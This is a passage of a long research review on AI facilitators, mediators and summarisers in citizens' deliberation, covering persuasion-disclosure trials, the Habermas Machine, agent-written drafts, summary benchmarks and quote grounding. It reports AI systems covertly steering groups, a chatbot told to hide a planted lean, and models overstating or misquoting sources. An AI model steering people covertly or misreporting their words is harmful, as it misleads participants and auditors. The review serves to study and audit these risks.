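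Other recent experiments are more encouraging. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a general warning before the conversation. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on a writing assistant when the researchers presented it as holding specific values.

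These results can be reconciled, because the systems may influence people in different ways. People can discount a chatbot's argument for a policy once they know why they are hearing it. Flattery may work through how people feel about themselves, which is one explanation Ibrahim and colleagues offer. A facilitator influences a group through who speaks first, which figure the group hears twice and which point the summary leads with. Participants can't easily discount this influence if they haven't recognised it as persuasion. Warnings about facilitators may therefore work less well than warnings about chatbots that openly argue, though no experiment has compared the two.

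A warning about intent to persuade also requires someone to admit that intent. A council that had told its facilitator to keep the discussion to "financially realistic options" would probably not call this an attempt to persuade.

### Showing the prompt

No published trial appears to have shown participants a facilitator's instructions and measured whether the facilitator then steered them less. The closest experiments used one-to-one chats, including a part of the light-touch study in which some participants also read about the motives of the chatbot they were about to meet. The case for disclosing prompts to protect against steering therefore relies on argument and the warning experiments.

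The charity experiment gives some idea of what might happen. If participants had read the summariser's prompt, they would have learned that it was neutral and must not suggest allocations, which was true as far as its instructions went. Many would have found this reassuring, and the AI would have gone on restating their figures. An attentive reader might have expected pressure to agree, because the prompt also tells the facilitator to help the group move towards one specific split, but nothing in the text would have pointed to the women's fund.

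In the flattery experiment, by contrast, the instructions stated the lean plainly, so anyone who read them would have found it. The prompt also included an instruction not to reveal them. The specific banners gave participants roughly the information they would have learned from reading the prompt. Participants' trust fell, but the chatbot's influence did not reliably fall. Reading the prompt before a discussion would probably do more good if participants could then change it or refuse to go ahead.

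Disclosure to auditors has a stronger rationale, since auditors can compare discussions across tables. In the rulebook study, the rules that the AI cited were logged for developers, while participants saw only its messages. Writing the rules in plain English had already helped during development, because it made bad rules easy to find. The researchers used an AI judge to improve the rules, and an early version of it produced a rule that the facilitator must intervene after a set number of messages. No human rater had wanted this, so the researchers rebuilt the judge.

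Auditors would find it harder to detect a habit that isn't written into any rule. To catch the repetition in the charity chats, they would have to count how often the AI restated each participant's figures in the transcripts, and compare the allocations with those of groups that had no AI. Organisers who publish the prompt but not the transcripts withhold the more useful evidence.

Researchers could run a planted-bias test of disclosure to participants. Suppose the lean moves opinion by 12 points, as in the invented library example, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if disclosure halves that effect. If average support varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 points, they need about 350 groups in each of the test's four conditions, or about 7,000 people in groups of five. If they also survey participants beforehand, and the answers reduce the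 unexplained standard deviation to 10 points, about 1,750 people are enough, slightly fewer than the smaller of the two ArgumentBot experiments recruited.

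## Experiments in which participants choose and amend AI drafts

Participants can compare written drafts and ask for changes, which is harder to do with a facilitator's spoken remarks. Most of the evidence on whether this helps comes from research on the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 UK residents, usually in groups of five.

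### From opinions to a group statement

Participants never talk to each other. The system deals with each of them in private, like a mediator going back and forth between two rooms. One question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
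3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. Participants rate and rank these winners, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant writes a critique of it, again in private.
7. The system goes through steps 2 to 5 again, this time with the critiques.
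8. Participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The developers trained the smaller model on rankings from earlier participants. It gives each statement a score *s* for each person, and the gap between two scores says how likely that person is to prefer one statement to the other:

P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores one point more, it is 73 per cent.

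The Schulze method matters when majorities disagree with each other. Suppose seven people rank three drafts about a library budget, which propose cutting opening hours (A), closing one branch (B) or raising the tax (C).

- three people: A, B, C
- two people: B, C, A
- two people: C, A, B

Draft A beats draft B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so no draft beats both of the others. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, each as strong as its weakest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 5, while C's win over A has a strength of 4. A's win over B has a strength of 5, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of 4. A therefore wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

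If the smaller model wrongly predicts the order B, C, A for one of the first three people, A's win over B shrinks to 4 to 3, C's win over A grows to 5 to 2, and B wins overall instead. Nobody in the group could notice, because each run uses predicted votes to discard 15 of its 16 drafts before anyone sees them. The drafting model and the smaller model are both versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, so the smaller one may share a bias that it would need to correct in the drafting model.

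### Better liked than human drafts

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups of six. The researchers randomly chose one member of each group as mediator, trained them and promised a bonus for every statement of theirs that the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer on average (126 words, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

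A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no significant difference in ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The panel judged the AI's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but this rating reflects how neutral a text looks.

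The human mediators were amateurs, and their groups had no critique round, so the comparison covers only first drafts. A professional with a day to work on the text might do better.

### What the critiques changed

Three further experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, tested the full procedure. Between 64 and 68 per cent of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. They might have preferred it because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then compared a revision that used them with one from a version of the system that had not been given them. Participants ranked the revision that used the critiques higher. If the reported effect comes from a standard logistic model, it corresponds to a preference of roughly 58 to 42, so some of the 64 to 68 per cent may be due to effort or order, while the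 rest is due to the critiques.

The critiques also moved the text towards the minority. The researchers converted each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated the mixture of majority and minority opinions that would fall at the same point as the group statement. If the majority sits at +1 and the minority at −1, for example, a statement at +0.42 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, because 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of a group, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

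Participants' own views tended to move toward the majority. In groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of cases and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. An amendment round can therefore give dissenters more space in the text while their numbers shrink. An assembly that judged its mediator only by how well the final statement represented the minority would miss this shift.

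### Less division

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. Across the three experiments, the score rose by an average of about 8 points after mediation. When one person in a group of five switches sides and turns a 3–2 split into 4–1, the score rises from 20 to 60, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

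Another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rated each other's opinions without any mediator, and their agreement did not change. The researchers take this as evidence that mediation, and not exposure to other views alone, brought people together. But the unmediated groups also skipped the critique round and so spent less time thinking about the question, which may explain part of the difference. The convergence doesn't seem to be specific to AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups converged to a similar degree when they had preferred the human mediator's statement.

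### A virtual assembly and a test for bias

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, then found 200 people who roughly matched the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without expert witnesses or a learning phase, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine.

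| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Only the first two changes are statistically strong. The other three barely pass the usual threshold, in what the researchers call an exploratory analysis of nine questions. Views on Brexit did not change.

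Most people in Britain would call four of these five shifts left-wing, and critics often suspect language models of leaning the same way. Discussion alone might also produce such shifts. Gastil and colleagues found a weak drift towards cosmopolitan views in deliberative polls with human moderators. The virtual assembly can't separate the machine's effect from that of discussion, because no group discussed the nine questions without the machine.

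As another test for bias, the researchers counted how many of the AI's statements for each group leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion, and checked whether groups with more such statements moved further towards "agree". The slope was 0.11 (p = 0.15), and they concluded that bias in the model did not explain the shifts. A similar test of whether a surplus of majority-leaning statements pulled people towards the majority also found no significant effect.

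This is weak evidence of neutrality. The estimate is positive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.26. If both quantities are proportions, as the description suggests, a group that saw only statements leaning one way could have had up to 26 percentage points more people move that way than a group that saw none. The test therefore could not rule out an effect as large as the 21-point rise in support that the Yale moderators produced by openly arguing for the long paper.

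Steering is also hard to detect with this test because the position scores track people's opinions only loosely (their correlation with participants' own ratings is 0.64), and noise in the measure of lean pushes the slope towards zero. The test compares groups with one another, so it would miss a lean in the same direction and by the same amount in every group, since their scores would be similar. It would also miss a slant in emphasis that doesn't show up as "agree" or "disagree".

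### No planted lean

None of the experiments gave the AI mediator a known bias, so they don't show how much steering a critique round removes. The rise in minority weight suggests that critiques pull a text towards the people it served worst. A draft slanted against the majority would probably draw even more complaints. But critiques may not remove an idea that the mediator adds.

In one published session, on whether voting should be compulsory, the AI mediator introduced a proposal of its own. The winning first statement mainly opposed compulsory voting and proposed that the government spend money on other ways of raising turnout, an idea that no participant had put forward. The drafts revised after the critiques differed from it only in small details. The proposal was reasonable, and the group may well have welcomed it.

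The evidence on the other two powers, choice and veto, is weaker than it appears. Participants always ranked several statements, and no experiment compared this with giving them a single draft, so the benefit of letting people choose is unknown. Participants never had a veto, since the last step offered two AI texts and no way to reject both. They could give a statement a low rating, but low ratings had no consequences.

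A planted-bias test would need few changes to the existing experimental setup. The experiment with 245 people already varied whether critiques were used. Researchers could instruct the drafting model to favour one side in a random half of the groups, then measure how much of the bias remains after each round and how much carries over into participants' own opinions.

### What the developers conceded

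By 2026 many of the same researchers were more cautious. Tessler and colleagues accept that the smaller model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or hold views that were rare in its training data, and that its errors could bias results in subtle ways, as a confusing ballot can. They suggest that the system could ask participants to clarify their preferences when its predictions are uncertain, or account for that uncertainty when counting the predicted votes.

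They also concede that the procedure assumes people write what they really think, and they call for deliberate attempts to break the system. They doubt that results from groups of five would hold for very large groups, where a system designed to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They don't know whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the outcome, since their paid participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

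In the surveys, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. These answers are less reassuring than they look, because the charity experiment showed that a participant can see little of a shift that appears only across many groups.

### Is seeking consensus a form of steering?

Training a system to maximise endorsement gives it a goal of its own, whatever its political leaning. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates a consensus statement. They think the second kind risks replacing deliberation. People might agree without having learned from one another or justified anything, and they would have less reason to feel bound by the result. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the 2024 paper, accepts that paper's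 statistics but calls for AI to support the human and relational side of deliberation.

The developers' own comparison gives some support to the objection. People who read the machine's statements converged, while people who only read each other's opinions did not, so at least part of that convergence seems to count as steering.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they are willing to live with. Common ground in this sense means information that everyone accepts as a basis for the next step. They add that most statements were compromises, since 96 per cent fell between the group's most opposed opinions on the scale from "agree" to "disagree".

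This is a good defence of the text, but it is less convincing about the participants, whose own positions also moved. In surveys after each question, 30 per cent said their view had moved closer to the group's. People can change their minds because they have learned something, so a shift alone is not evidence of manipulation. It matters whether their final views depended on the mediator. Several different statements may each win wide support in the same group, so researchers could show one of them to a random half of a large group and another to the rest. If the views of the two halves then diverged, the choice of statement would be steering them, even if both halves were satisfied with the statement they saw.

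Until someone runs that test, the safest course is to use such statements as material for discussion. Revel and Pénigaud compare them to a compass, which suggests a direction, and warn against letting them settle where the group must go. Enríquez and colleagues would offer several options instead of one recommendation, because participants anchor on a single text.

### When the AI also picks the next question

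*Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested a procedure called Dynamic Deliberation, which gives the AI more influence. Participants post comments on an online platform. Between rounds, the AI writes a consensus statement for them to vote on and proposes a focus for the next round, chosen to extend the emerging agreement. The comparison groups kept discussing the original question.

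The paper reports that conversations with the AI were more nuanced and that participants preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, the lab has been working with the government of Washington, D.C., and a researcher on the project described the reception of the final petitions as overwhelmingly positive. Enríquez, who has warned about machine-made consensus, leads the project.

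Participants can vote down a consensus statement, but the facilitator's choice of focus is harder to check. A facilitator that always asks about the area of growing agreement gives less time to whatever people still dispute, and an objection that is never discussed has little chance to win anyone over. The strong effect on people with extreme views could have arisen because the AI helped them to be understood or because the procedure wore them down, and measures of nuance and preference don't show which.

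### Drafts from the participants' side

Participants using the Habermas Machine could criticise a draft but not submit one. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform that accepts drafts from users' AI agents. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins deliberations on the user's behalf, where it writes an opinion and ranks the candidate statements. It can add its own statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The platform applies the Schulze method to the rankings to choose the winner.

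Models of agenda-setting support a right to add text. To test its value, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement on ten deliberations. For each agent, two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, decided whether a method's statement represented the agent's user better than a statement produced from a single plain instruction. They also scored how specific a course of action each statement gave.

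| Method | Preferred to the plain instruction (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) | Actionability, 1–5 (OpenAI / Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model writes one statement, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Open authorship did best on representation, although Low and colleagues had feared that agents would write statements to win and so represent people badly. The pool written by one model did worse than the plain instruction. These results fit the argument that choosing among a mediator's drafts protects people less than adding drafts of their own.

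The evidence is shaky, though. No human rated the statements, and the two judges differ by 61 points on the one that a model wrote to be specific, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what users would say. The agents' statements had also built up over weeks on the live platform, while the others were produced quickly.

Having many authors also doesn't guarantee a diversity of views. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted from their notes scored 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view.

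Another problem is that the platform places each late statement in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent ranks again. Each agent had exactly one ranking per deliberation, which suggests that none of them ranked again. If so, a late statement would lose to any statement that most earlier agents had put in the top half of their lists, however good the late one was.

### How often people correct a draft

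All of these protections depend on people using them. Habermolt users can edit what their agent wrote, ask it to try again or withdraw the opinion, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own system, 8 had revised one.

Users of an experimental website have little at stake, and they were absent when their agents wrote. An assembly member who has given up five weekends will surely read more closely. The low revision rate may also mean that most opinions were accurate, though this is doubtful because the agents' writing was so similar. The platform doesn't record why people revise, and Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether the agent got it wrong or they changed their minds.

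There is little direct evidence on how much people edit AI drafts in real deliberations. The Habermas Machine's critiques don't provide it, because the procedure asked every participant for a critique and the machine did the rewriting. Still, organisers can learn from the contrast between the two systems. A link that invites corrections will probably attract few, whereas scheduling time for every member to object produces objections that improve the text.

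Organisers could test how carefully members read the drafts by deliberately leaving something out. At a few randomly chosen tables, the overnight draft would omit a point that most of the table had made. A researcher could count how many of those tables asked for it back, then restore it before anyone voted.

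## Tests of AI summaries against what participants said

Members can ask for an omitted point to be restored only if they notice the omission, but researchers can check for omissions by comparing a summary with what people wrote or said. Such tests measure accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about steering. In the charity experiment, for example, the AI facilitators may have steered groups just by restating participants' own proposals.

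### Ten questions and 4,500 raters

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions, AI summaries and human ratings of those summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from US residents, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how to change the tipping system. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from sets of ten or more opinions.

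Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- representativeness: how far it reflected the rater's own perspective
- informativeness: how much useful information it gave
- neutrality: how balanced it was
- policy approval: whether the rater would be happy for policymakers to use it

None of the raters had written any of the opinions being summarized. A summary could therefore represent its ten source opinions completely accurately and still get a low rating from someone whose view none of the ten shared. The human ratings measure how well a summary covers public opinion in general, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

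To score more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. They used it to compare 18 AI summarisers, this time scoring each summary against the opinions it was based on. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.125 equals one point on the raters' five-point scale. The best model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.622 across the four dimensions and the worst, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.550, or roughly 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5. Scores rose as the number of opinions went from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off, so an AI that summarises one table of seven at a time could probably use more opinions than it gets.

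### Minority opinions

For two of the questions, on the effects of US tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per question and defined a minority in two ways. The first was people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For the second, software converted each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning and picked out the opinions least like those closest to them.

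| Gap in representativeness between minority and other opinions | Tariffs | How AI changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| Minority by the person's own account | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Minority by the software's measure | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The largest gap is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and the others are 0.2 to 0.3. When the researchers applied the software's definition to all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036 and was similar for every summariser. This shortfall is small but systematic, since groups of the same size picked at random had a gap of about 0.001.

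The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than a tenth. One person felt alone in being unsure about tariffs, although many others had written much the same. Another made the rare argument that tariffs restart conversations about race, but didn't feel like an outsider.

Neither definition matches the minority that matters most in an assembly, the losing side of a vote. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among people who were positive, negative and neutral, so its results can't show whether summaries neglect the smaller side. It would not have classed most of the 21 opponents of library closures in the budget assembly as unusual. Some of the gap is also unavoidable, since a fair summary of 1,000 opinions could reasonably leave out one person's use of AI to help ferment kombucha. DeliberationJudge might also give unusual opinions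 lower scores whatever the summary contains, which the random groups can't rule out. Because no people wrote summaries for comparison, the data can't show whether an AI meets Weinberg's proposed standard of preserving dissent about as well as human summarisers do.

The order in which a model reads the opinions seems to matter less. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model either the first 500 or all 1,000 opinions on each question and found no consistent trend in whether early or late ones fared better, although the paper's introduction mentions "order bias" among its findings. The result is mildly reassuring for an organiser who has to feed in the tables in some order, but it does not apply to the order in which the finished summary presents its points to members.

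### Can an AI audit an AI?

An AI auditor would be cheap enough to check every summary from every table. The researchers gave language models the same rating task as the human raters to see how closely the models' scores would match people's. The correlation between AI and human scores never exceeded 0.4, so the AI scores accounted for at most 16 per cent of the variation in the human scores.

Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the ratings can't show how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. But DeliberationJudge reached correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 on the same test, so the ratings do contain a pattern that the general-purpose models missed.

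The AI judges were weak on neutrality, the dimension most closely related to steering. With five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness but only 0.23 on neutrality. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Training a specialised judge doesn't solve the problem for assemblies. On two questions it had not seen, about phones in schools and flexible work, DeliberationJudge's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.14 on neutrality and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. Nearly every assembly has a new question, so organisers would need new human ratings each time to know whether the judge works.

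### Tying each claim to a quote

Quote grounding replaces a broad judgement about a summary with many small checks. A typical version has five steps:

1. Software divides the transcript into numbered passages, each with a speaker and a time.
2. A model selects passages that bear on the topic and copies them word for word.
3. An ordinary program searches the transcript for each copied string and rejects any it can't find.
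4. The model writes the summary and attaches at least one surviving quote to each claim.
5. Readers click on a claim to see the quote in its place in the transcript, or to play the recording.

*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes BCause, a discussion platform that uses a looser form of test. Each policy recommendation links to the passages of the meeting it came from, and a human curator reviews the AI's interpretation of the transcript before it enters the online discussion. The civic organisations that helped design the platform had asked for these links.

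The string search in step 3 needs no AI, and anyone with the transcript can repeat it. It catches invented quotes, which can get past human editors. ChatGPT and Claude fabricated several of the quotes in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, according to the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026).

But a quote can pass the search and still mislead. If a member says "I'd support closing it if the buses kept running", a summary could quote only "I'd support closing it", which is an exact match. The search also doesn't show whether the quote is typical of what people said, or whether it supports the claim beside it. The transcript itself can also contain errors. Speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones, and sometimes adds words that nobody spoke, as Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) note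 in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*.

### How often the quotes are real

Good models rarely invent quotes when they are given the source. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions from research articles and quote the passages they relied on.

| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Match, allowing ellipses and formatting differences | Neither a match nor a faithful paraphrase |
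|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 97% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 84% | 94% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 97% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 91% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 42% | 62% | 14.5% |

The last two columns depend partly on an AI classifier that agreed with a hand check 89 per cent of the time. A strict string search would have rejected a fifth of GPT-5.4's quotes, although nearly all of them were faithful, largely because the model often shortens quotes with an ellipsis. Banning ellipses and having the model try again is safer than allowing them in the search, because an ellipsis can remove a condition such as "if the buses kept running".

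Evidence from discussions is more limited. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes workshops in which an AI extracted information from group transcripts and had to supply supporting quotes. The researchers also extracted the information by hand for two of the five groups, and the results "largely overlapped", which is encouraging but doesn't give an error rate. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) traced all the AI's sampled quotes back to the original data.

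### How often the quotes support the claims

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 222 questions about medical guidelines to 14 models and told them to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. The researchers then checked whether each quote was real and, using another AI as judge, whether it supported every detail of the claim.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quotes fully support |
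|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% |

Most of the shortfall came from claims with a detail that the quote lacked. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking aspirin daily from 12 weeks, but the quote it attached mentioned the dose and not the 12 weeks. The detail was often elsewhere in the text the model had read. When the judge searched that text, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37 to 85 per cent, but a reader who saw only the quotes couldn't have known which claims the text supported. Asking the models to support every point helped most of them but did not eliminate the shortfall.

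A rarer failure, overstating the strength of a source, is more worrying for assemblies. Claude Opus 5 did this in about 6 per cent of the claims for which it supplied a genuine quote, for example by turning "should" into "must". GPT-5.4 did so in about 3 per cent. In an assembly, the same error would turn "I could live with fewer libraries" into support for closures. If such errors mostly favoured one side, they would steer the group, even though each claim came with a real quote.

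These rates probably make the models look more accurate than they would be at summarising a discussion, since each question had an answer in a well-organised document. Participants interrupt each other and change their minds. A summary also needs some claims, such as "most members agreed", that no single quote can establish.

The AI judge did well on this narrower task. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.85 and with the AI at 0.86 and 0.81. An AI auditor therefore looks usable for checking whether a quote supports a claim, but much less so for judging whether a whole summary is balanced. DeliberationBank can't show whether an AI would spot a deliberately slanted summary, because its summaries came from a neutral prompt.

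### Whether readers follow the links

Citations to participants' own words help only if readers open them. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, turned 2,480 pieces of residents' feedback on a disputed school rezoning plan into 124 short stories that cited the residents' words. Over four months, only 12 per cent of users interacted with the citations, although many interviewees said they valued them. At that rate, six members of a 50-person assembly would use the citations.

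The stories show how far a text can drift from its sources even when every citation is accurate. The AI wrote each one by merging three to five quotes from different people into a single first-person narrator. People reviewed and edited the results, but none of the stories described the actual life of any one resident.

Assembly members have more at stake than visitors to a website, so more of them might click. Still, organisers would do better to assign someone to check the claims. If a report makes 100 claims and five are misleading, a checker who examines 30 picked at random has an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five.

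Participants' approval of an AI summary is a poor substitute for checking it against what they said. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran AI-assisted conversations with more than 2,500 Americans and reported in *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* that over 90 per cent felt the summary represented their opinions. A summary that mentions everyone's view once could get the same approval and still misstate how common each view was.

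VoicesView, a tool that Yan and colleagues built for residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, summarises comments from city council meetings and links every claim to the speaker's words and to the video. After 72 residents had tried it, the share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28 to 46 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and nothing about the councils had changed. The survey measured how residents felt about local politics, not whether the summaries were accurate.

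### Four genuine quotes and a misleading summary

Suppose 40 people speak about closing a high street to cars on Saturdays. Thirty are in favour and ten are against. Of the 30, 24 talk about children's safety and six only about the atmosphere. An AI writes this summary:

*Members were divided. Supporters said it "would be nice to sit outside" and "might feel more lively". Opponents said "my mother can't walk from the car park" and "I'd lose my Saturday deliveries".*

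All four quotes are genuine, complete and in context, and they support the claims beside them. But a reader would wrongly guess that the group had split evenly and that the supporters had little to say.

| Added rule | Corrects the even split? | Corrects the feeble case for closure? | Would help if the AI had left out the ten opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State how many spoke on each side | Yes | No | Partly: readers learn that ten objected, but not why |
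| Draw two quotes at random from each side | No | Almost always | Yes |
| Add a section on dissent | No | No | Yes |

Printing the counts would improve this summary most. Choosing quotes at random would deal with the remaining problem, because the chance of drawing both supporters' quotes from the six who mentioned only the atmosphere is about 3 per cent. The quotes have to be drawn separately from each side. If a program picked four of the 40 speakers at random, there would be a 30 per cent chance that it picked no opponents and a 21 per cent chance that it picked two from each side again. A dissent section would not help here, because the opponents already have more than their share of the text, and it might make the split look even closer. It guards against the opposite error, in which "members supported the closure" stands above four supporters' quotes. Organisers who don't want to print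 numbers could instead allot the quotes three to one, as in a proportional slate of statements.

The problem also arises outside invented examples. For the four topics that VoicesView suggested to its users, the researchers tried to pair each comment that took a clear position with one that took the opposite position. This is a good way to show people both sides, but it doesn't show how many residents were on each.

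### Who does the counting

A language model shouldn't produce the counts from its impression of the text. Yan and colleagues had two small models estimate what percentage of the comments in a collection concerned a given topic. When the models read comments found by searching for that topic, their estimates were off by 51 percentage points on average. About 35 per cent of those comments were on the topic, compared with about 10 per cent in a random draw. With randomly drawn comments, the error was 28 points. Even when the prompt contained the correct figure, the error was 7 points, partly because one model sometimes replaced that figure with its own. Larger models would probably do better, but there is no need to rely on them. A model or a person can assign each speaker to a side, and a program can count the speakers on each side. If organisers show members how they have been classified,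 members can point out mistakes.

Votes are an even better check on a summary, since they include the views of people who never spoke. The summariser described in Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* works from participants' statements and their votes on them, so its account of agreement is supported by vote counts.

Counts can influence a group too. Facilitators of deliberative polls are not allowed to call for a show of hands on the issue, and the ten opponents of the street closure might go quiet on learning there were only ten of them. In the budget assembly, a count would have had the opposite effect by showing the 21 opponents of library closures that they could block the plan. A count is a more legitimate influence than an AI's choice of adjective because it comes from the members. The mediator could still influence the group by choosing when to reveal the count, so organisers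 should fix the timing before the assembly starts.

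## Randomised trials of deliberation with and without human moderators

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform hosts video discussions, mostly for deliberative polls, without a human moderator or an automated one that talks. It writes no AI summaries, so organisers have none to check. To compare it with human moderation, researchers in Finland randomly assigned people to use the platform or have a human moderator.

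### A moderator that doesn't talk

Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants up to December 2025. More than 30,000 people have used it since 2018. At the largest event, in December 2022, 7,863 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse.

Groups usually have 8 to 15 members. Members click a button to join a speaking queue that the whole group can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds while the software mutes everyone else, although a member can interrupt for 15 seconds, for example to report a sound problem. In early tests, a more complicated queue divided speaking time slightly more equally, but people preferred one they could understand.

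| Rule for human moderators | What the software does | Who still has a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Give no opinions | Never summarises or takes a position | Nobody |
| Add no facts | Shows only arguments vetted beforehand | The organisers, who approve and order the list |
| Hold no show of hands | Runs anonymous polls, only on process | The participants |
| Get everyone to speak | Caps each turn and prompts people who stay silent | The organisers, who set the times |
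| Make sure both sides get a hearing | Names neglected arguments in some prompts | The software, which estimates what the group has covered |
| Keep the discussion civil | Flags abusive language and polls the group about it | Human supervisors |

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, which reports on one of these polls, calls the platform "AI-assisted" because the group makes the important decisions itself. For example, any member can propose moving on to the next topic. The proposal passes if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond, so two members can end a topic if nobody else answers. The software makes a group move on only when it has overrun its time by 20 per cent or, on the last topic, as soon as time runs out.

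### Where the software can still tilt a discussion

The software chooses content only in some of its written prompts, which ask what people think of the vetted argument that the group has discussed least. It tracks which of these arguments have come up, and shows a prompt when nobody has spoken for 20 seconds or when one member has been silent, typically for three minutes.

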